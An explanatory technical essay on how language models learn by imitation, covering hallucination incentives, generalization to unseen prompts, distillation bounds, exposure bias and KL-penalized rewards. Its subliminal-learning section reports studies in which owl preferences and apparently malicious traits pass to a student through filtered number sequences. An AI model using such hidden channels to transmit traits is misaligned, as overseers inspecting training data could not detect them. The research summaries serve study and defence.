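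*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that better calibration does not fix errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. This is a good objection to calibration as a remedy, but a weaker one to the classification bound, which also covers models too limited to represent a pattern. For example, Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although spelling is not an arbitrary fact.

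### When the teacher knows more than the student

Fine-tuning can add to the problem. Suppose a teacher correctly states an obscure person's birthday, which the student doesn't know. The student says "I don't know" with probability 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 365 dates. Its loss on the teacher's answer is log 3,650, or about 8.2. If the student stops saying "I don't know" and spreads all its probability evenly over the dates, the loss falls to log 365, or about 5.9. Training can lower the loss this way without teaching the student any birthdays. Memorizing the date would lower the loss further, but it wouldn't help the student with other people's birthdays.

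John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. The opposite mismatch is also harmful. If the teacher says "I don't know" about something the student knows, the student learns to withhold knowledge. The right example therefore depends on what the student knows, which the people writing example answers usually can't see.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning a model on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly, and it hallucinated more as it learned them. Kalai and colleagues add that the hallucination rate can fall at first and rise only later, so the increase may not appear in a short training run.

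Developers can change the data by first testing the student and then writing "I don't know" as the example answer wherever it fails. They can also change the objective by rewarding the student for abstaining, as in *K2-Horizon*, where the reward is 0.25. This reward applies to the student's own answers, so whether abstaining scores better than guessing depends on the student's chance of being right. But if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing is at least as good as abstaining, however unsure the student is. Kalai and colleagues found this all-or-nothing grading in nine of the ten benchmarks they examined. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and subtracting 9 points for a mistake.

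It is an open question how much of today's hallucination comes from missing knowledge and how much from the incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically.

### Prompts outside the data

Written out token by token, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})$$

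where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the $i$-th example answer. Every term belongs to a prompt in the file and a prefix, meaning the tokens written so far, of an answer in the file. Unlimited data would not change this. In the formulation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, prompts come from a fixed distribution and answers from an expert, so a prompt with zero probability under that distribution never contributes a term. The same gap opens inside a single answer when the student writes a prefix that the teacher would not have written.

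If the student were a table with a separate row for each prefix, training would leave every row outside the file at its starting value. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. For a small step of size $\eta$ that raises the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

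$$\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The architecture and the current parameters determine the size and sign of this product. The teacher influences only which $x$ and $y$ appear in it.

Two students trained on the same examples can differ on unseen prompts because they started with different weights. Suppose a student has two weights and outputs "yes" with probability $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It is trained only on the prompt (1, 1), for which the teacher outputs "yes" 98.2% of the time. A perfect fit requires $w_1 + w_2 = 4$. Each training step changes both weights equally, so a student that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 2), and one that starts at (−2, 2) ends at (0, 4). Both match the teacher on (1, 1), but on the unseen prompt (1, 0), the first outputs "yes" 88% of the time and the second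 50%. More examples with the prompt (1, 1) would not reduce this difference.

Supervised fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, which is usually an advantage. The roughly 10,000 examples used for InstructGPT could not cover everything users ask, and the model's answers on other topics relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that imitation can change behavior that has no visible connection to the examples. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a filter removed the 23–38% of outputs that broke the required number format, and 10,000 of the rest became training data. The student trained on these numbers was a copy of the same base model without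 the instruction about owls. When the base was GPT-4.1 nano, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favorite animal rose from 12% to about 60%.

Harmful traits can pass to a student in the same way. Scientific American reported that students trained on numbers from teachers that seemed malicious gave unethical and dangerous answers more often, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

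van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three open models and added politicians, actors and chess moves. For each trait, they trained a second student on 10,000 outputs from a teacher without the preference. With the model Qwen2.5-7B and number sequences, this control named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in 0.06% of answers, against 78% for the student of the Trump-loving teacher. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the number sequences of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale (AUC) where 0.5 is chance. But some animals became less popular after training on their own numbers, and the model Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait.

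A calculation for small changes explains why unrelated prompts can transmit a trait. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher's trait comes from a small parameter change $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number prompts. On those prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and the product of this step with the teacher's own change is

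$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. The argument applies only when the student and teacher start from the same parameters, because the same outputs can correspond to different parameter changes in another model. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models.

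The signal appears to depend on small details of the sequences. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced it to the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal.

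It is less clear whether the effect matters in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction. The rank of the correction controls how complex it can be. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, the figure was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and nearly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction before the conversation) differed between training and testing. At rank 32, removing that prompt for the test reduced the figure from 50% to 13%.

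However, the trait can persist through a chain of students. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten models, each a fresh copy of the base model trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the base model never did so in 300 answers. These figures may not be typical, because two of the three chains were chosen for teachers whose outputs passed the filter unusually often. A student in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) acquired a teacher's habit of becoming peppier as a conversation went on, although it was trained only on single exchanges.

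The fragility is a good reason to doubt that number sequences are a major route for hidden traits in practice, but one clean case is enough to show that fitting a teacher on some inputs can change how the student behaves on others. Reward-based training can also have unintended effects like this. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes traits passing from a judge model to a student through the judge's scores alone, though only for some pairs of traits and some students.

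### Is the teacher a ceiling?

A common claim is that an imitator can at best equal its teacher. This follows from the loss, which is lowest when the imitator matches the teacher's distribution. In the four-answer example, perfect imitation even lowered the score from 0.50 to the teacher's 0.40.

The claim is correct when there is one teacher, the record of the teacher's answers is faithful, and developers use the student exactly as trained. Most training fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

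A student trained on examples from many teachers can be better than any of them. Suppose a chemist is right 90% of the time about chemistry and 50% about law, and a lawyer the reverse. If both write only about their own field, a perfect imitator is right 90% of the time in both fields, while each teacher averages 70% across the two. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this skill selection. The improvement comes from the data, with no change to the loss or the sampling, and it requires the prompt to indicate who is likely to be answering.

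If several weak teachers answer the same questions, a student that imitates them exactly gets only their average score. Sampling from the student at a lower temperature can raise that score. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so low temperatures favor the most probable answers. Suppose a group of chess players finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of three different mistakes 20% of the time. A perfect imitator plays the best move 40% of the time at $T = 1$, 57% at $T = 0.5$, and nearly always as $T$ approaches zero.

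Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Transcendence*. They trained one model on games between players rated no higher than 1,000 and another on games between players rated no higher than 1,300. At very low temperature, both models played at about 1,500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less varied play in its data. Low temperature works much like a vote among the players, so it draws on knowledge the group already has. It doesn't help when the teachers share a mistake, like answer A in the four-answer example.

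Developers can also select the data with a reward. If we keep only the teacher's right answers in the example, B makes up 75% of the file and C 25%, and a model trained on this file with ordinary maximum likelihood scores 1. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, went further and used search to produce its examples. Its network proposed moves, a tree search looked ahead to find better ones, and the network then learned to predict both the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The move-prediction part of the loss was cross-entropy, as in imitation, but the teacher was the student with extra computation, so the teacher improved whenever the student did.

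Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a different objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), one that applies without any change to the loss, the data or the sampling. He argued that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. Suppose an author picks the primes 53 and 61, multiplies them, and writes "3,233 = 53 × 61". A model that predicts the text from left to right sees 3,233 first, so it has to factor the number when the author only had to multiply. With large primes, perfect prediction would require an ability that no author has. Similarly, a model has to predict an experimental result that the person reporting it only had to copy down.

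This shows that the objective doesn't limit the student to the author's level of skill. The best possible student matches the author's distribution over whole texts, but given the first half of a text, it can complete tasks that the author could not. The argument doesn't show that training will produce such abilities, and Yudkowsky did not expect models to factor large numbers. A student that can't factor them will still reduce its loss somewhat by learning what primes look like.

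When the objective is changed to a reward, the model is no longer trained to match the teacher's distribution. In the example, the teacher never answers D, so filtering the teacher's answers can't produce it. But the starting model gives D a probability of 0.05, so it can sample D during training on the reward and learn to answer D often.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the choice between imitation and reward matters less than whether the desired behavior is already within the model's reach. They express both methods as reweighting the starting distribution $p_0$:

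$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}$$

This resembles a formula from physics in which low-energy states are more probable, hence the "free-energy" view in their subtitle. In reward-based training with a KL penalty, the energy $E$ is the negative reward. For SFT, they define it as $-\beta \log(p_{\text{demo}}/p_0)$, where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the example answers, so answers more common in the examples than in the model have negative energy.

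For SFT, this formula is more a notation than a finding, because any target distribution fits it as long as $p_0$ is nonzero wherever the target is. The useful part of the proposal is "accessible support", the set of behaviors that a model can produce with a limited number of samples and limited computation. Training is elicitation if it makes these behaviors more frequent and creation if it adds new ones to the set.

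Li and Liu distinguish behaviors the model already produces regularly, rare ones that repeated sampling finds, ones that require a long series of unlikely steps, and ones out of reach. They suggest search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps for behaviors that require many unlikely steps, and new information for those out of reach. The boundaries depend on the budget, and they offer no unique way to measure them, so two researchers could classify the same result differently. They propose sampling the starting model many times before crediting training with a new capability. They also note that a comparison of SFT with RL means little unless it states where the example answers came from, since SFT on solutions found by search is a much stronger baseline than SFT on ordinary ones.

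A behavior with probability one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand samples. If its probability is one in a billion, that chance drops to about one in a million, so reward-based training would almost never have an instance to score. Maximum likelihood can train the student on a behavior it has never produced, because a single example from a teacher adds a term to the loss. The lower the probability the student assigns to the example, the larger that term is.

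## Errors over long outputs, and students that cannot represent the teacher

Maximum likelihood trains a student to predict the next token after text that the teacher wrote. When the student generates text, each token follows what the student has already written, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worry that one mistake produces a prefix unlike any in the training data, after which further mistakes are more likely, so long outputs go wrong even when the error per token is small.

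### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, quantified this worry for tasks such as driving. Let $H$ be the number of steps in the task (the horizon), and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the student's expected total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most $H^2\epsilon$.

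Until its first mistake, the student is on the teacher's path, where we know its error rate. After that we know nothing about its behavior, so we assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Suppose there are $H = 100$ steps and the average error rate on the teacher's path is $\epsilon = 0.001$ per step. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the chance of having made one by step $t$ is at most $0.001t$, so the expected cost is at most $0.001 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5.05$. If they all fall on the first step, the student errs there with probability 0.1 and incurs a cost of 1 at all 100 steps, so the expected cost is $10 = H^2\epsilon$. If each mistake added a cost of 1 only at the step where it happened, the expected total would be 0.1.

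When mistakes are spread evenly and there is no recovery, the exact expected cost is 0.055 for 10 steps and 4.9 for 100, so making the task ten times as long raises the expected cost 89-fold. The growth can be almost as fast when mistakes are reversible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula by Kääriäinen that fits a task where one mistake flips every later output until a second mistake flips them back. The formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes for 100 steps.

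### Asking the teacher about the student's states

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples. It trains a student on the teacher's demonstrations. Then it runs the student, asks the teacher what it would do in each state the student reached, adds these answers to the dataset, and trains a new student on everything collected so far. It repeats this for many rounds and keeps the student that does best in validation.

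The improved bound depends on how well the teacher can recover from a mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterward. Consider a sequence of policies that follow the student for the first $t$ steps and the teacher after that. At $t = 0$ this is the teacher, and at $t = H$ it is the student. Two neighboring policies differ in a single action, taken in a state that the student reached. If the student's error rate in such states averages $\epsilon$, the $H$ differences add up to at most

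$$u H \epsilon$$

If the teacher can steer a car back onto the road within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and the bound for 100 steps is 0.5 instead of 10. If the first mistake sends the car over a cliff, $u$ is about 100, and asking the teacher does not improve the bound.

However, $\epsilon$ is the error on the teacher's states in the quadratic bound and the error on the student's states in DAgger's bound. The error on the student's states can be small only if a single policy in the student's class fits the teacher on all the states collected. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in two video games, with a person as the teacher in one and a planning program in the other.

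People are slow at answering thousands of questions about a student's mistakes, but a teacher model can answer them quickly. On-policy distillation uses such a teacher to train a language model on the student's own outputs, usually by reducing the reverse KL from student to teacher.

### Why the horizon can drop out

The quadratic bound holds for a given $\epsilon$ but does not establish how small training will make it. Foster and colleagues worked this out for log loss and reached a different conclusion about long outputs.

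Their argument has three steps. The first is that minimizing log loss token by token amounts to maximum likelihood over complete outputs. In tasks with an environment, the probability of a complete trajectory also includes the environment's responses, but these don't depend on the student's parameters, so they don't affect which student wins. Next comes the Hellinger bound for maximum likelihood, which applies to complete trajectories and contains no $H$. The last step turns distance into reward as before, but for a total reward between 0 and $R$. The student's expected reward is below the teacher's by at most

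$$R \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations.

A tighter bound holds when the teacher is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to a prompt. If the student gives that answer with probability $1-q$, the squared Hellinger distance is $2 - 2\sqrt{1-q}$, which is at least $q$. The student can lose reward only when it gives a different answer, so its loss is at most $Rq$, and therefore at most $R$ times the squared distance, with no square root. In the earlier example with a million candidate policies and 10,000 outputs, this lowers the bound from 0.061 to 0.0037. Both figures are the same whether each output has 10 tokens or 10,000.

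This does not contradict the earlier theorem. In the deterministic case, the probability of deviating anywhere in the output is at most 0.0037. The average chance of first deviating at a given step is therefore at most 0.000037 over 100 steps, and over 1,000 steps the bound is ten times smaller. Although a longer output gives the student more chances to go wrong, its demonstrations also contain more of the teacher's decisions to learn from.

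For the bound not to grow with length, the range of the total reward must not grow with length either, which holds when a proof or program is simply right or wrong. If each step earns up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows with $H$, although still not with $H^2$. The steps must also share parameters, as they do in a transformer. If each step had its own million candidates, $\log|\Pi|$ would be proportional to $H$. For random teachers, Foster and colleagues have a tighter version of the bound that depends on how much the teacher's random choices affect its reward, so a teacher that varies only its wording is nearly as easy to imitate as a deterministic one.

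They also prove that in the worst case, methods that query the teacher during training can't improve on these rates. DAgger can still help on particular problems, but a long horizon alone is not a reason to expect it to.

The remaining assumption is realizability, meaning that the student's class contains the teacher.

### What a limited student does to log loss

Suppose a teacher writes 100-token answers, 99% of them entirely in English and 1% entirely in French. The student can't condition on its earlier tokens, so it samples the language of each token independently. Since 1% of the tokens in the data are French, maximum likelihood gives French a probability of 0.01 at every token. The student then writes an answer entirely in English with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and almost all its other answers mix the two languages.

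The same class contains a much better student, one that always writes English. Its squared Hellinger distance from the teacher is 0.010, compared with 0.80 for the maximum likelihood student. The maximum likelihood student's distance would be 0.11 if answers were 10 tokens long. The better student assigns zero probability to 1% of the data, so its log loss is infinite and maximum likelihood training does not choose it.

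In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how severe this problem can be. They measure a method by its approximation ratio, which is the squared Hellinger distance between the teacher and the student the method finds with unlimited data, divided by the smallest such distance for any student in the class. If the ratio grows with $H$, errors amplify over long outputs.

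For log loss, the ratio can be infinite. If no student in the class gives a token a probability more than $W$ times smaller than the teacher's, the ratio is at most about $H \log W$ for a fixed probability of failure, and some problems come close to that bound. With $W$ equal to a million and $H$ equal to 1,000 tokens, $H \log W$ is about 13,800, so the bound is informative only if some student in the class is extremely close to the teacher.

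Training on several separate parts of the data and then choosing carefully among the resulting models makes failures rarer. When the teacher's probabilities are available, mixing a little of them into the student's during training removes the need for a limit $W$. Neither change removes the factor of $H$, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that sums token-level losses can remove it in general, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a problem in which the best student's squared distance is only $2^{-H}$, which is still very small when multiplied by $H$. The English and French example shows amplification large enough to matter in practice, but it concerns log loss, not token-level losses in general.

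The data contain enough information to avoid this problem. The $\rho$-estimator compares candidates on whole outputs using a bounded substitute for the logarithm, so it doesn't rule out a good student for assigning zero probability to a few outputs. Its approximation ratio is a constant. But it has to search for the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, and each comparison involves a product of $H$ probability ratios, which makes the search impractical for large models.

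A faster method with a similar guarantee probably doesn't exist. The evidence comes from a simple class of models that predict each token from a weighted sum of fixed features. Log loss is easy to minimize for this class, but no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio that grows more slowly than every power of $H$, under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain hidden patterns are hard to find in noisy bits. This result doesn't rule out a ratio of $\sqrt{H}$, or a better one for learners with access to the teacher's probabilities. For two-token vocabularies, the paper gives an algorithm that learns the output in chunks of $K$ tokens and reduces the ratio to about $H/K$, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

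### Testing students that can match their teacher

If misspecification is the problem, plain SFT should do well whenever the student can represent the teacher. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They made each teacher by training a base model with RL, then trained fresh copies of the same base model to imitate it, one by SFT on the teacher's answers and another by on-policy distillation. The student can represent the teacher because the two share an architecture.

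They used three tasks:

| Task | Base model | Teacher outside the student's class |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reference solutions |
| GSM8K: school word problems | Llama-3.2-3B, after SFT on reasoning examples | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| DeepScaleR: harder mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None |

In a Countdown problem, the goal might be to make 24 from the numbers 8, 3, 2 and 1, and one solution is 8 × 3 × (2 − 1). For this task, the SFT student was trained on five of the teacher's solutions to each question. The students trained on DeepScaleR were tested on two other sets of problems, AIME (from an American mathematics competition) and MATH.

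On all three tasks, SFT matched the RL-trained teacher. On-policy distillation was no more accurate than SFT and learned no faster. SFT also needed far fewer samples than the RL run that produced the teacher. But students trained on the reference solutions to Countdown, or on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's answers to GSM8K, fell well short of their teachers, even though DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solves more than 95% of GSM8K.

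These experiments test the realizable case well because they vary the training method and hold the teacher and the base model fixed. If errors accumulated over long outputs for reasons unrelated to the student's capacity, SFT should have fallen behind on at least one task.

The evidence is weaker for teachers outside the student's class, partly because they differed from the RL-trained teachers in more than representability. Countdown's reference solutions, for instance, are not a model's own reasoning, and answers from a distant model may be harder to learn even for a student that could represent them. An RL-trained copy of the base model is also an unusually close teacher, since a KL penalty kept it near its starting point on each task. Zhang and colleagues also did not run on-policy distillation with the outside teachers on these tasks. They rely on earlier work for the finding that it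 beats SFT when a large model teaches a small one.

### A bottleneck without a horizon

Zhang and colleagues also prove that offline imitation can fail even when the student gives a single answer, so errors cannot accumulate over steps.

Each prompt has three possible answers. The first is right, and the teacher nearly always gives it, but the student can't produce it. The student can produce the second, which is right, and the third, which is wrong. The teacher gives the second with probability $1/C$ and never gives the third. The teacher and the best possible student are therefore always right, but the demonstrations rarely contain the only right answer the student can produce.

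With $C = 100$ and 50 demonstrations for a prompt, that answer is missing with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. The student then has to guess, so it ends up wrong on 30% of prompts. With $C = 1{,}000$, it ends up wrong on 48%. In general, for any method that sees only $n$ demonstrations, some problem of this kind leaves the student's expected score below the best possible by at least a constant times

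$$\min\left\{1, \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{n}\right\}$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of the best student's probability for an answer to the teacher's probability for the same answer. When the teacher is realizable and has a perfect score, $C = 1$ because the best student can be the teacher itself.

A student that can query the teacher's probabilities solves the problem with one query per prompt. It queries the probability of either of the two answers it can produce. If that probability is above zero, that answer is correct. Otherwise, the other answer is correct.

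The advantage comes from having the teacher evaluate the kind of answers the student gives, and these answers don't have to be on-policy. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for a method that draws every answer from the base model before training and has the teacher score them. The bound depends on how well the base model covers the best student's answers, which it usually does better than a distant teacher. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly finds that the teacher's own trajectories can be enough for reverse-KL learning if a certain ratio of trajectory probabilities is bounded, and that common online algorithms can fail under misspecification.

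### When a distant teacher is still useful

A student can differ greatly from its teacher and still do nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs, using 840 answers from each to AIME problems. Their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points, but the total variation distance between their distributions of answer length was 0.30, and they differed by 29 points in how often the word "wait" appeared. A guarantee based on the distance between the models would allow a loss of at least 30 points in accuracy, because that distance includes differences in style that may not affect correctness.

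Whether imitation works therefore depends on which differences from the teacher the student can't avoid. In a small example, an answer is a point $(x, y)$ in the plane, and it earns a reward of 1 if $y \ge 0$. The teacher's answers follow a bell curve centered on $(-2, 2)$ with variance 1 in each direction. Two classes of students have the same spread as the teacher, but one must center its answers at a point on the line $x = 0$, and the other at a point on the line $y = x$.

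For bell curves with equal spread, the reverse KL is half the squared distance between their centers, so the best imitator in each class is the one centered nearest the teacher. In the first class, that student is centered on $(0, 2)$ and earns an expected reward of 0.977, the same as the teacher. In the second class, it is centered on $(0, 0)$ and earns 0.5. The second class contains much better students, including one centered on $(2, 2)$ that would also earn 0.977, but imitation selects the student closer to the teacher in $x$, even though $x$ has no effect on the reward.

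The example separates useful teachers from misleading ones, but it doesn't show an advantage for on-policy distillation. When the spreads are equal, the forward and reverse KL are identical, so maximum likelihood training with enough data would produce the same two students.

The general condition starts from a score based on the teacher's probability for an answer, usually the log-probability, and splits it into parts:

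$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x) = \alpha\, r(x,y) + h(x,y) + b(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is positive and measures how strongly the score follows the reward, $h$ collects the teacher's other preferences, and $b$ depends only on the prompt. Any score can be split this way. The assumption is about $h$: among students whose average score is within $g$ of the best, none may gain more than $d$ from $h$ compared with the highest-reward student. Subtracting the average scores of two such students gives the result that the trained student's reward is at most

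$$\frac{g + d}{\alpha}$$

below the best in its class. If one unit of reward is worth 10 units of log-probability, and $g$ and $d$ are both 0.5, the student loses at most 0.1.

The condition holds if the teacher's probabilities mostly track correctness. It also holds if they depend strongly on other features that don't distinguish between the good students. For example, the teacher might assign higher probability to short solutions, while every student that solves the problems needs long ones.

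To test this, Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The student's score, averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025 and over three runs, rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They then estimated the bound from 162 saved versions of the student, and the bound was lower for the Skywork teacher at every value of $g$ they tried.

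The agreement is encouraging, but a comparison of only two teachers can't separate the effect of this condition from the effects of their other differences. The estimate also comes from the training runs whose outcome it is meant to explain, so it doesn't yet show that a developer could use the condition to choose a teacher in advance.

### Noisy teachers and long student outputs

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose a reason other than misspecification for the success of on-policy distillation. They cite reports that this method beats SFT even when teacher and student share an architecture, and suggest that the teacher is a noisy version of a better one. At each step, it acts like the clean teacher with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise makes a random error. The student's goal is to do as well as the clean teacher.

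If $\eta$ is 0.05, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no error. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations that offline imitation needs grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, which is about 170 for 100 steps and 28,500 for 200. If the student instead queries the noisy teacher along its own path, the number of rounds it needs grows only with $H^2$, because an error in one of the teacher's replies doesn't change which state the student visits next. This is consistent with the guarantee of Foster and colleagues, which concerns the teacher that produced the data, including its noise.

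Sriraman and colleagues tested a version of on-policy distillation designed for noisy teachers. It clearly beat SFT and standard on-policy distillation at adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time, and on GSM8K with the teacher sampled at temperature 4. With clean teachers, it was only competitive with those methods, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that SFT is hard to beat when the teacher is good and the student can represent it.

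On-policy distillation also has difficulty with long outputs, because the teacher must score text that it would not have written. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the teacher's guidance became less useful on longer student-written prefixes, and training became unstable first at late tokens and then at earlier ones.

Di and colleagues offer one mechanism for the case of several teachers, where minimizing the average reverse KL leads to a geometric mean of the teachers' distributions. Suppose two teachers both take the right first step with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. After the wrong step they continue identically. After the right step they word things differently, and each further token multiplies that branch's total weight under the geometric mean by 0.95. Over 100 tokens, the weight of the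 right step falls from 0.9 to about 0.005, while the wrong step keeps its weight of 0.1. After normalization, the ideal student takes the right first step only 5% of the time, although both teachers favor it. When training also holds the student close to its starting model, Di and colleagues treat that model as an additional teacher, so the effect doesn't require two separate teacher models.

### Loss, model class or optimization

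Studies disagree about whether exposure bias, the mismatch between training and generation, makes a language model's errors accumulate. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch lowered quality somewhat, but the loss did not grow with prefix length, and models often recovered from bad prefixes. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues found that errors do accumulate and harm the text, and that perplexity does not capture this.

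Perplexity depends on the average log loss per token, so a small gap in perplexity can mean a large total gap over a long output. By the chain rule, the forward KL for a whole output is the sum of the expected forward KLs at each token, measured on the teacher's prefixes. Suppose a student's log loss is 0.001 per token above the teacher's entropy, which raises perplexity by 0.1%. Over 10 tokens the total KL is 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard inequality $\text{TV} \le \sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$ then limits the student's shortfall in expected reward to 0.07. Over 1,000 tokens the total KL is 1 and the limit is 0.71. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but the student's low perplexity no longer guarantees that.

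The remedy depends on what causes the 0.001. If the student's loss is at the minimum on its training data but higher on new outputs from the teacher, it needs more demonstrations. If the training loss is too high, either the optimizer hasn't found the best parameters or the model class is too limited to represent the teacher. Longer training or a better learning rate can fix the first problem but not the second. The two look alike in the student's outputs, because a student that could represent the teacher but hasn't learned to will make the same kinds of mistakes as one that can't.

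Changing the loss is worthwhile when the class contains a good student that minimizing log loss does not select. The student choosing between English and French is an example. The teacher never mixes languages, so any student that sometimes mixes them has infinite reverse KL, and minimizing reverse KL selects the student that always writes English, without a larger model. If no student in the class could write a coherent answer, changing the loss would not help, and the developer would need a larger model or one that can condition on its earlier tokens.

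When the student can represent the teacher, log loss does not cause the errors over long outputs. Foster and colleagues show that its guarantee depends less on output length than the guarantees for squared error or a simple count of mistakes. Their theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting student, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Still, SFT with ordinary optimization recovered the teacher's accuracy on Countdown, GSM8K and DeepScaleR, so exposure bias left no visible gap for on-policy training to close on those tasks.

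## The distribution each objective aims for

Suppose the student can represent any distribution over answers, the data are unlimited, and the optimizer finds the best parameters. Maximum likelihood training then produces the teacher's distribution. Reward-based training produces a distribution that depends on the reward, the starting model and the strength of the KL penalty.

### Reward without a penalty

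In the four-answer example, B, C and D each earn a reward of 1 and A earns 0. A model has an expected reward of 1 whether it always answers B, always answers D, or divides its answers equally among B, C and D. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, every policy that gives all its probability to correct outputs is a global maximum. The objective therefore doesn't determine which of these policies training will produce.

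Small differences in reward break such ties, so if D earned 1.01, always answering D would be the only optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, regard this as a flaw in the objective even when the reward is exactly right, because a language model should produce a range of outputs. They concede that someone who asks for a translation may want only the best one. Even then, a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and comparing several samples often gives better answers than taking the single most probable output.

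### The optimum with a KL penalty

For one prompt, the expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

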